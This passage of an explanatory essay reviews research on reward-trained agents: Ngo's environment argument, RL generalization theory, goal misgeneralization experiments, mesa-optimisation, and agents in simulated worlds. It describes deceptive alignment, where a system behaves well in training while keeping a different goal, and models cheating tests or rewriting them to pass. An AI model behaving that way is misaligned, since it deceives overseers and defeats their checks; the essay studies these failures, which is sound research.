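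He then proposes a thought experiment to separate the effect of the environment from the effect of brain size. He imagines giving an animal species as many neurons as a human, in a brain that weighs no more than before and needs no energy. Its body stays fixed while its brain evolves for a hundred million years, with no humans around. Almost any species would gain some narrow abilities useful in its habitat, but Ngo expects that few would ever do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Many animals are too solitary to benefit from language, and others have no limbs that could use complex tools. Some would soon exploit other animals so well that further intelligence would bring them little benefit.

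This is an intuition about an experiment that nobody can run, and Ngo admits that the selection effect weakens it. Chimpanzees share most of our evolutionary history, so their prospects are closely tied to ours. Distant species may also share hidden advantages with us, such as sexual selection, or the limited storage capacity of DNA, which might prevent evolution from memorising good behaviour. A training environment would not have these features unless someone put them there. The thought experiment still suggests that adding computing power, like adding neurons, may produce only better versions of the skills that the environment already rewards.

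Unlike evolution, AI developers can choose the environments in which their systems learn. For example, they can give a system human language from the start, so it doesn't have to invent one. Ngo accepted this but thought other features would be harder to supply. Even the best video games were far from supporting flexible use of tools, and a system might need thousands or millions of example theories before it learned to reason scientifically instead of repeating known science. He remained "very uncertain" and concluded only that people should expect AGI to take longer than they otherwise would.

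### Objections from Gwern, Byrnes and Shah

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected, in the comments on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, that a shortage of environments was not holding the field back. Progress on Go had not been limited by the lack of a good simulator. Researchers had not yet built a single agent that mastered all 57 games in a standard Atari collection, so another 500 games would not have helped them. GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had announced a few weeks earlier, had not completed even one pass through its training text. In *Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argued instead that many failings of neural networks disappear as the networks grow, and that larger networks also generalise better.

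Ngo replied that slow progress in existing environments was irrelevant, because different environments might lead to AGI much faster. He asked whether researchers with algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times the computing power would know what to apply them to. If they wouldn't, environments would eventually become the bottleneck. This answers Gwern's examples well, but it turns the claim into a prediction about later years.

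The disagreement continued in a written exchange in September 2021, in which Ngo and Yudkowsky took opposite sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the view that AGI could threaten human survival, argued that posing a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it, so making environments harder would be easy compared with making AIs smarter. By 2025, some people were blaming disappointing results on crude environments and expecting performance to jump once companies acquired good ones. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) thought that rapidly improving environments were unlikely to push progress above its existing trend. Yudkowsky's argument seems right for puzzles that a program can make harder, but it applies less well to the office work that Barber and Denain describe, where good tasks and graders are expensive to make.

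The researcher Steven Byrnes thought that the architecture (the design of the network and its learning method) mattered more than the environment. Early humans faced a chicken-and-egg problem, because speech is useless without listeners who understand it. A system that learns from human text skips this problem, and GPT-3 had already picked up many human concepts. Byrnes believed that GPT-3's architecture held it back, and that a better architecture might produce an AGI from the same text. Ngo agreed about the chicken-and-egg problem and edited his essay to say so. But he expected learning methods to become more powerful and more general, without human knowledge built in, so what they learned would still come from the environment.

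Later events at least partly favour Ngo on this point. DeepSeek R1 was a transformer, like GPT-3, and its developers improved its reasoning by changing its training. Some other design might still have learned to reason from text alone, as Byrnes expected.

Shah raised the most damaging objection. The plausibility of hard paths had been one of his main reasons for expecting AGI later than many of his colleagues did, but GPT-3 showed a good deal of generality after training only on text. He now put more weight on the idea that designing the environment "won't be too hard". Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought, but added that GPT-3 arguably did well at language without being able to reason, much as chess programs had done well at chess.

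### Why the best policy in training can fail on a new case

The theoretical counterpart to Ngo's argument concerns a much milder challenge, in which an agent trains on a limited number of cases and then meets new cases of the same kind. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it learns to read every map perfectly, so map-reading earns the most reward. If it misreads maps of new zoos more than 5% of the time, it would do better to peek there, but training has taught it to use the map.

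They then built a guessing game to test this. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and picks one of ten labels for it. A right answer scores 0 and ends the game. A wrong answer loses the agent 1 point, and it has to guess again at the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total.

To see what the agent should do, suppose there are only three labels and the picture is new. Going by everything the agent learned in training, there is a 60% chance that the picture shows a shirt, a 30% chance that it shows a coat and a 10% chance that it shows a dress. The agent could adopt any of these strategies:

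| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Guess "shirt" every time | 8.0 |
| Choose at random each time, with the best fixed probabilities | 1.7 |
| Guess "shirt" once, then choose at random from all three labels | 1.2 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.5 |

An agent that always guesses "shirt" makes no mistakes 60% of the time and 20 the other 40%, for an average of 8. An agent that works by elimination makes one mistake if the item is a coat and two if it is a dress, so its average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. An agent with no memory of its earlier guesses can't eliminate anything, so it does best to vary its answer. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with no limit on guesses, this agent should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's chance of being right. Here that gives about 47% for shirt, 33% for coat and 19% for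 dress.

Once the agent knows the label of every training picture, its first guess is always right. Every strategy that starts with its best guess then earns the maximum reward in training, and the agent gets no practice at responding to mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with a standard method. It gave the same label at every step, and on new pictures it repeated its wrong answers until time ran out. Two variants with the same training performance did better on the new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked by elimination.

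The general result treats the agent as uncertain about which environment it is in. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be everything the agent could learn from its training cases, and let $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ be the probability that the true environment is $\mathcal{M}$, given that evidence. If $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average in $\mathcal{M}$, then its expected reward in testing is

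$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

In the clothing game, each $\mathcal{M}$ is a different way of labelling pictures, and all of them agree on the training pictures. Ordinary training finds the best policy for one such environment, but the agent needs a policy that does well on average across all of them, and the two policies can be very different. Suppose that at each step an action earns 1 point in 99% of the possible environments and loses 199 points in the other 1%, while doing nothing earns 0. Always taking the action is the best policy in 99% of the environments, but it averages −1 point per step, which is worse than tossing a coin to decide whether to act.

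The best policy for an agent without memory may even consist of actions that aren't the best in any environment. Suppose there are two equally likely environments, and a left lever earns 1 point in the first and loses 2 in the second, while a right lever does the reverse. Each lever loses half a point on average, so the agent should pull neither, even though one of them is the right choice in each environment. An agent with memory could pull a lever once, see what happened and use the correct one from then on.

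These results support Ngo's claim that a training score is a poor guide to performance elsewhere. They don't depend on the new cases being unusual, since the new pictures come from the same source as the old ones. But the problem shrinks with more training cases, and Ghosh and colleagues accept that with enough zoos the robot could learn to read maps. Failure is also far from certain in any particular case. They prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large but don't estimate how large it usually is. Their own training method, which accounts for the uncertainty, beat a standard one on three of the four video games they tried.

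*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which builds on the same analysis, explains why training on a large collection of tasks may not solve the problem by teaching the agent how to learn. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent faces a different task each time, so it can practise working out which one it has. The clothing game has one true set of labels, and the uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data. An agent that had practised telling a thousand known tasks apart would not necessarily be prepared for a new one.

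Unlike the clothing agent, language models can read their own earlier attempts. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask whether reward teaches models to use those attempts. They point out that a model that has memorised the answers to its training questions can earn the maximum reward, so the standard objective gives it no incentive to learn to try an approach, notice that it failed and switch. In a toy task, a model earned reward only by repeating a given symbol exactly three times, and the test used different symbols from the training. A model trained the standard way memorised the training solutions and failed the test. A model trained with a method that keeps several hypotheses open and discards those that the evidence contradicts learned to find the answer. On mathematics problems, this method also beat GRPO while using up to 50% fewer tokens.

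In a simple example of the theorem behind this work, four answers are equally likely. A model that commits to one succeeds a quarter of the time, while a model that can try each and see the result always succeeds eventually. *ECHO* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that gather evidence over several turns. For any number of turns $d$, there is a task on which an agent that updates its beliefs always succeeds, while one that ignores the evidence succeeds with probability at most $2^{1-d}$, or 1 in 512 for ten turns. The gap depends on the agent getting feedback when it is wrong. A coding assistant gets this from failed tests, but a model answering an exam question has to check its own work.

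Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reward-trained models often go back and correct themselves. One likely reason is that developers train them on questions they often get wrong, which gives the models the practice at correcting mistakes that the clothing agent lacked. The theory therefore gives less reason to expect failure when the training tasks remain hard.

### What later language models changed

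Around 2020, people who thought the environment mattered often looked to simulated worlds. Hansen (2017) had argued in *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence* that general AI would require agents with humanlike abilities and environments. In an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Ngo recalled that DeepMind did very little work on language at the time because its leaders believed that intelligence needed data from a body acting in a world. Language models developed broad abilities without such bodies or environments. The same model can now write software, prove new theorems and discuss a novel, so the most capable systems are no longer narrow in the way that chess and Go programs were.

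The success of the GPT models is strong evidence against Ngo's forecast and against any claim that a simple training target must produce a narrow system, since predicting the next token is about as simple as a target can be. By 2021, Ngo had come to think that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuum. To memorise more and more patterns from the real world, a network has to represent them abstractly and infer some from others, which gradually gives it a model of the world. He conceded that he had adopted this view only after seeing the GPT models succeed.

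But GPT-3 became broadly capable by predicting text, without any training by reward. Its success is evidence about text as an environment, and it does little to weaken Ngo's argument about games. Game-playing agents trained from scratch did not become comparably broad, although their networks were usually far smaller, which makes the comparison imperfect. A defender of hard paths can also say that human writing is one of the rare suitable environments, and that it took people thousands of years to produce. This reply is reasonable unless it is used to dismiss every success as an exception.

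None of this changes the selection effect in human evolution, or the point that a score on one task does not measure ability on others. In 2021 Ngo still expected rich artificial environments to be hard to build. He thought a disaster caused by open-ended reinforcement learning was a long way off, mainly because of this difficulty and the slow arrival of long-term feedback from the real world.

The biggest change in reward training is that it now starts from a base model instead of a random network. A random network may never find the carrying procedure for addition. A base model's training data includes thousands of explanations of it, and the model will sometimes use it unprompted, so a reward for correct sums can strengthen it straight away. The training data also includes a great deal about guessing what an examiner wants and cheating on tests, and reward can strengthen those methods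 just as easily when they work.

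## The case that general ability can come with the wrong goals

Silver and Ngo disagreed about how widely the skills of a reward-trained system would apply. A third view, whose usual example is humans, is that the same training can make a system broadly capable and still leave it pursuing a goal its designers did not intend.

### Evolution and human desires

Natural selection favours organisms that pass on more of their genes. It produced people who can do physics and build computers, but few of them care how common their genes become. They want food, status, sex and friendship, which tended to help our ancestors have children who survived. Many people now use contraception to have sex without having children.

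Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, used this analogy and suggested why selection might favour such desires. A child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing a toe, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would first have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Early humans also had no way of discovering that genes exist, so a desire to spread them would have required an inborn idea of what a gene is.

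The analogy shows that strong selection for one thing can produce capable minds that pursue other things. It is only one case, though, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote that they did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

Some critics deny that humans are an example of misalignment. *Are humans misaligned with evolution* calls humanity a success by evolution's measure because the species has spread so widely. This is true of the past, but the analogy is about what people aim at, and their aims can stop serving reproduction when circumstances change. Fertility in most rich countries is now too low to keep the population stable. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes a narrower point, that fitness concerns the spread of traits and not of DNA molecules. If it concerned DNA molecules, organisms would carry spare copies of their genome in every cell, since this would take almost no resources.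 People's indifference to DNA is therefore very weak evidence of misalignment, but a couple who prefer travelling to having children are still an example of it.

A more serious problem is that evolution and AI training work differently. Evolution can't adjust a brain directly. It changes the genes that set up a learner, which then learns from scratch over a lifetime before selection takes another small step. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that we don't train AI systems this way. Pope was arguing against predictions of a sudden jump in ability, but the difference also matters for goals. Evolution could not correct anyone's desires during their lifetime, whereas a developer who notices an unwanted habit can train against it the same day, though this helps only with habits that show up while someone is checking.

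### Systems that search for ways to reach a goal

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on a goal represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Many trained networks may be like the bottle cap and just follow rules of thumb that training selected. But training could also produce a network that does its own searching, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser.

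They use a simple model to explain when this would happen. Suppose an environment contains $N$ situations that each require a different policy, and training can apply a total amount $P$ of optimisation. Training could spend all of this on rules of thumb, but it would have to divide the effort among the $N$ situations. It could instead spend $f(x)$ on building a search procedure of power $x$, which the system can use in every situation. Each situation then receives

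$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Let $P$, the total available, be 10,000, and let $f(x)$, the amount used to get $x$ from search in each situation, be $x^2$. The rest is divided equally among the situations as rules of thumb. With 10 situations, the best choice is $x = 5$, where search adds 5 to the 997.5 from rules of thumb. With 1,000 situations, using everything for rules of thumb provides only 10 for each, while using everything for search provides 100, so varied environments favour systems that search.

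People also hope that variety will make a system general, so the conditions that favour general ability may also favour a system with a goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the model makes questionable assumptions. They share Ngo's concern that training may not be able to find such a system by small steps, since half a search procedure may be useless.

Training affects a learned optimiser's goal only through its behaviour, so the goal has to agree with the reward only on the training tasks. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will behave identically until they have to choose between a blue door and a red chair. Hubinger and colleagues expect wrong goals to be common because they far outnumber right ones, and because some are simpler or take less computation to pursue. In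 the worst case, which they call deceptive alignment, the system understands the training well enough to behave as its designers want while keeping a different goal.

### Reward as a way of strengthening habits

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward makes some actions more likely in some situations, and so "chisels cognitive grooves" into a network. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before the reward, the robot's network is processing where the rubbish is and how to grip it. Training therefore strengthens computations such as "if there is rubbish in the centre of view, grab it", but not "get the button pressed", because the network wasn't computing that before the reward.

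If the robot later learns how the button works, it still has no particular reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and it would then put away less rubbish.

Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the bin. Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that real agents don't meet the theorems' conditions. If people met them, they would eventually seek out a drug they had never tried, even if it were on the other side of the world.

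Turner's essay mainly concerns policy-gradient training. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. For example, a system that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the highest fits that description by design. Turner also acknowledged that training on a broad mix of tasks might strengthen thinking about reward, because such thinking helps with both mazes and sonnets, while a habit suited to mazes helps only with mazes. Turner had not analysed systems that begin as pretrained language models. Today's language models begin that way and train on a broad mix of tasks, so we can't tell from the essay alone whether they seek reward. Later experiments have measured this.

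Hubinger and Turner agree that a system trained by reward need not pursue reward. Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with a system that has one goal and searches for ways to reach it in any setting. Turner describes many learned computations, each strengthened in particular circumstances, so behaviour in a new setting would depend on which computations that setting triggers. The two views are closer than they sound, because Turner also expects an intelligent robot to work towards a tidy world in a wide range of situations.

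They differ more clearly on what designers should do. Hubinger and colleagues divide the problem into making the reward express what the designers want and making the learned goal match the reward. Turner thinks designers should not look for a reward that would be safe to maximise, since the trained system probably won't maximise it, and should instead choose rewards for the habits those rewards build in the system.

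### The coin experiments

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the best-known demonstration, an agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

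The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been exactly what the designers wanted, so a bad proxy did not cause the failure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two problems can also occur together, so a model trained on a flawed reward can learn a goal that differs even from that reward.

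The failure is hard to see in the raw scores because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The first agent could plausibly have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues tested what the agent was pursuing by replacing the wall at the end with one it could walk through. The agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. However, the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin, which counts against the idea of a single learned goal. Langosco and colleagues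 state that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisation.

The researchers found a similar failure with a goal that was only a means to an end. An agent in a maze earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

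In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent far more likely to go for the coin. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, however, the agent kept relying on the location until the cheese's position in training varied over quite a large area.

### Shields and bad guides

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that simply running an agent for longer can expose a wrong goal. Their agent moved around a grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gained one point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster, unless it had a shield, in which case the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. It trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting.

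In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although it had never received a reward for picking up a shield. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

In another case, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training it could follow an expert bot that took the right route. Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed this bot, moving skilfully around the obstacles while collecting repeated penalties, and did far worse than a random policy.

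By contrast, the agent got stuck and achieved almost nothing when its view was turned upside down. A competent agent with a wrong goal can therefore do more damage than an incompetent one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) concludes from this difference that a better model of the environment should reduce failures of ability but can make the effects of a wrong goal worse, because the system plans more competently towards that goal.

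None of these experiments measures how common such failures are. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the effect, though the sphere-following agent came from other researchers' work on imitation.

### How much variety is enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem with a mouse that earns reward for finding cheese. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so going to the corner works nearly as well as looking for the cheese.

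Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the mazes, and the highest possible reward in any maze is 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best score, it may stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as a good solution if the share of mazes where the two goals differ is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

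Their remedy is to choose mazes by regret, the difference between the best achievable reward in a maze and what the mouse earns there. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so the method gives it more of those mazes. They prove that a policy whose regret is within a small margin of the best possible is also within that margin of the highest possible reward under any mix of the available mazes.

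In the experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two of three tasks until about 10% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In the third task, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods worked at 1% in the corner maze, and the strongest one worked in every task even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. That version was given the best possible score for each level, which usually isn't available in real training. With an estimated score instead, it did worse than ordinary training on a task with keys and chests.

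The remedy also needs a correct reward in the unusual cases. For the coding assistant that rewrites tests, someone would have to create tasks where cheating and honest repair lead to different results, and grade them correctly. This is difficult, and the same difficulty is why proxies are common.

More recently, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them again on another object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen. By giving each object a single score, they correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the pairs they had held back. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though they had never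 had to choose between two rewarded objects during training.

Goals from the first stage also persisted through the second. If both objects were red, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for red and taught it less about the new shape. This is a reason to doubt that later training will simply replace an earlier goal. It also partly supports both sides of the Hubinger–Turner disagreement, because the agent's preferences were consistent overall but made up of separate preferences for colours and shapes.

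Shape usually mattered more than colour in these experiments. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Researchers can apparently predict the goals of agents similar to ones they have already tested, but there is no simple rule for which feature an agent will learn to pursue.

### Whether the agents could have had the right goal

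The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved-coin example to explain goal misgeneralisation. A sceptic could object that such a small agent had no concept of a coin as something separate from the end of a level, so it never rejected the right goal. A system that understood coins and what people wanted with them might not make this mistake.

For the coin agent, the objection is probably right. Langosco and colleagues compared its predictions of future reward on images with and without a coin, and the coin made no discernible difference. The objection is less convincing for the other agents. The agent with the keys could recognise chests, since it opened them. The agent that followed the bad guide could observe its own penalties, so it had the information it needed to change course. These facts don't prove that either agent had a concept of the intended task, but lack of information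 can't fully explain their behaviour.

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten worked examples in which a computer asks a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. The instructions said to give the answer once all the values were known. When the expression was 6 + 2, Gopher asked, "What's 6?" It had presumably seen the number 6 many times in its training text, but it followed the pattern in the examples. Gopher was imitating text and had no training by reward, so the result shows only that a system can have a concept without acting on it.

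The evolutionary analogy supports a stronger reply. Biologists understand genetic fitness very well, but this has not made them want to maximise it. Their desires formed long before they learned the theory.

Unlike the coin agent, language models have already read a great deal about honesty, helpfulness and what people usually mean by a request before reward training begins. Reward can then strengthen behaviour that already depends on the intended concept, which is a good reason to expect fewer mistakes like the coin agent's. But language models also already know about graders and rewards, which Turner's robot did not when its training began, so reward can also strengthen reasoning about the grader from the start.

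## Agents trained from scratch in simulated worlds

A language model learns so much before reward training begins that it is hard to tell how much of its ability comes from the reward. Agents that start as random networks in simulated worlds give cleaner evidence. They have not been trained on human text, so whatever they can do comes from the reward, the environment and the design of the network. Over about a decade, researchers have trained such agents in increasingly varied worlds, from one fixed game to billions of generated tasks.

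### Single games

In 2015 DeepMind published a method that learned to play several Atari games at a superhuman level from only the screen and the score. The same method worked for each game, but every game needed its own network. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) pointed out that each network had to play its game millions of times.

Small changes to a game can make such an agent fail. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on Breakout, where the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against bricks. When they moved the paddle slightly higher, the agent's score fell sharply. A person would hardly notice the change, because they know that balls bounce off paddles. The agent had presumably learned which movement to make for each pattern of pixels, and moving the paddle changed the patterns.

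More practice at the same game doesn't teach an agent to play others. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* describes a program that trained for 260 billion steps and reached first place on the one-on-one ladder of an online strategy game whose rules take about a minute to learn. The training never rewarded the program for being able to play anything else.

A superhuman program can have large gaps in its skill even within one game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program built on the same ideas as AlphaZero. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. It created positions in which KataGo made blunders that a competent amateur would avoid, and human players could learn the same method. KataGo had trained against copies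 of itself, which rarely created such positions.

AlphaZero's method is also not fully general, because people design its representation of the board and moves by hand for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) compares it with general game playing programs, which derive these representations from a formal description of a game's rules.

### Thousands of levels of the same game

One remedy is to vary the game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun for this purpose a few years before other researchers moved its coin (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). A program generates its levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others.

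*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes nine agents, each trained for 256 million steps on the platform game CoinRun. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level on every attempt. An attempt lasts about 100 steps, so the agent with 100 levels played each one roughly 25,000 times. It solved nearly all of them, but only around two thirds of levels it had never seen. This gap narrowed as the training set grew, but it was still substantial below 4,000 levels and visible at 16,000. The ninth agent, which saw about two million levels once each, did best on new ones.

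When an agent trains on 100 levels, remembering where to jump in each one earns as much reward as learning to judge gaps. With two million levels, memorising a route doesn't help because the agent never sees the same level again, while judging gaps helps on almost every level. Only the variety of levels differed between the two cases, not the reward, and this changed which solution the agent learned.

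*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Procgen benchmark, which extended the test to 16 games. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and some games needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between scores on training levels and new ones. Larger networks did better on new levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels raised the agents' scores on the training levels too. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that agents learn skills on the easy levels in a large set and then use them on the hard ones.

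The researchers also ran a test with a fixed sequence of levels, as in many ordinary video games, where the agent had to finish each level before moving on to the next. The agent got steadily further, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found it had learned almost nothing it could use.

These results support part of the case for reward. An agent with no prior knowledge can learn a skill that works on new levels, and it is fairly predictable when this will happen. But generalising to new instances of a trained task is the weakest sense of "general", and it can take 10,000 examples where a person needs a handful.

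### Competition in hide-and-seek

In Procgen, people write the program that varies the levels. Competition between agents can produce variety without such a program, because every improvement by one side gives the other a new problem. Ngo listed agents setting one another harder problems as one feature that might lead training towards general intelligence.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the reverse. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. All agents could push objects or lock them in place, but they earned nothing for doing so.

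| Approximate number of episodes | What the agents had learned |
|---|---|
| Early training | Seekers chase and hiders run away. |
| 25 million | Hiders push boxes together to build a shelter and lock them. |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb over the walls. |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps away before the seekers can move. |
| 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. |
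| 458 million | Hiders lock every box and ramp before they build. |

The simulation let an agent move a box while standing on it. The researchers had not planned for this box riding, which the seekers discovered by themselves.

As with the squirrel in "Reward is Enough", one simple reward led to several abilities that nobody rewarded directly. To test whether these abilities were general, Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks in the same simulated physics. The agents had to count objects that had moved out of view, lock a box and return to the start, lock several boxes in an unknown order, place boxes on marked spots, and build a shelter around an object. The researchers let the agents continue training on each task and compared them with agents that started from random networks and agents that had first trained to seek out unfamiliar situations.

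The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and finished with higher scores than both comparison groups in three of the five tasks. That is a modest result for hundreds of millions of episodes, particularly as the new tasks used familiar objects. Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents' skills were hard to reuse because they were entangled with one another. For example, a hider that has learned to build a shelter to escape seekers may not have learned to move a box to a chosen place as a separate skill.

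### How a network with fixed weights can learn

The hide-and-seek agents needed more training for each new task. Two 2016 papers, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues), showed that an agent can learn a new task without any change to its weights, the adjustable numbers in its network.

The training process picks a task at random, without telling the agent which one it is. The agent then makes a series of moves, often over several attempts at the same task. Its network has a memory that carries over from one attempt to the next, and at each step it receives its last action and the resulting reward as well as what it observes. At the end, training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts, clears the memory and picks another task. In symbols, training looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise

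$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M})}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid o_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, o_t)$$

where $p(\mathcal{M})$ is the collection of tasks, $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward. The policy depends on everything that has happened since the task began. No single action is right in every task, so the weights that do best are ones that use the early rewards to work out which task this is. After training, the researchers freeze the weights. The agent still improves at a new task, because the contents of its memory change.

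Wang and colleagues trained an agent on tasks with eleven levers and five pulls per task. One of the first ten levers pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays a tenth of the good lever's number, so a payment of 0.2 means that lever 2 is the good one. The good lever changes with every new task. An agent that tries the first ten levers in turn until it finds the good one earns 11 on average. An agent that pulls the eleventh lever first earns at most 1 on that pull, but then collects 5 four times, for a total between 20 and 21. The trained agent used this second strategy. It had learned to give up immediate reward for information, although nobody had programmed it to explore.

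Duan and colleagues found similar behaviour in a maze that the agent saw in first person. The agent usually reached the target faster on its second attempt, although it sometimes forgot where the target was.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more ambitious design in *On Learning to Think* (2015). One network learns to predict everything the agent experiences. A second network, the controller, chooses the actions and learns to send queries to the first network and use the outputs. For example, if the predictor has learned facts about gravity that would help the controller throw a ball, the controller only has to learn how to extract them. This may be much easier than learning about gravity from the reward for good throws. The proposal was theoretical, but it somewhat resembles training a base model with rewards.

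In the lever experiment, the agent learned to handle new sets of levers but did not learn to handle mazes. When an agent learns to learn, its generality depends on how varied its training tasks are, rather than on how varied the levels within a task are.

### XLand and AdA

DeepMind made the largest attempts to supply that variety. Its Open-Ended Learning Team (2021) built XLand, a generator of three-dimensional worlds, for *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. Each task combines a landscape, the other players and a goal for each player. The agent receives its goal in a simple formal code and earns reward whenever the goal is satisfied. For example, the goal might be for the agent to be near a purple sphere while its opponent is not.

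Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, covering 3.4 million different tasks over 200 billion steps. The training process kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. After training, the agents earned at least some reward on every computer-generated test task except a handful that people couldn't do either. They could also take part in hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which the researchers had kept out of training.

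Earning at least some reward is a low bar. The agents often seemed to move objects around until the goal happened to be satisfied, then stop. This works in many XLand tasks and is reasonable in an unfamiliar situation, but it is far from planning. More impressively, with about 30 minutes of further training, the agents learned some difficult new tasks that randomly initialised agents could not learn at all.

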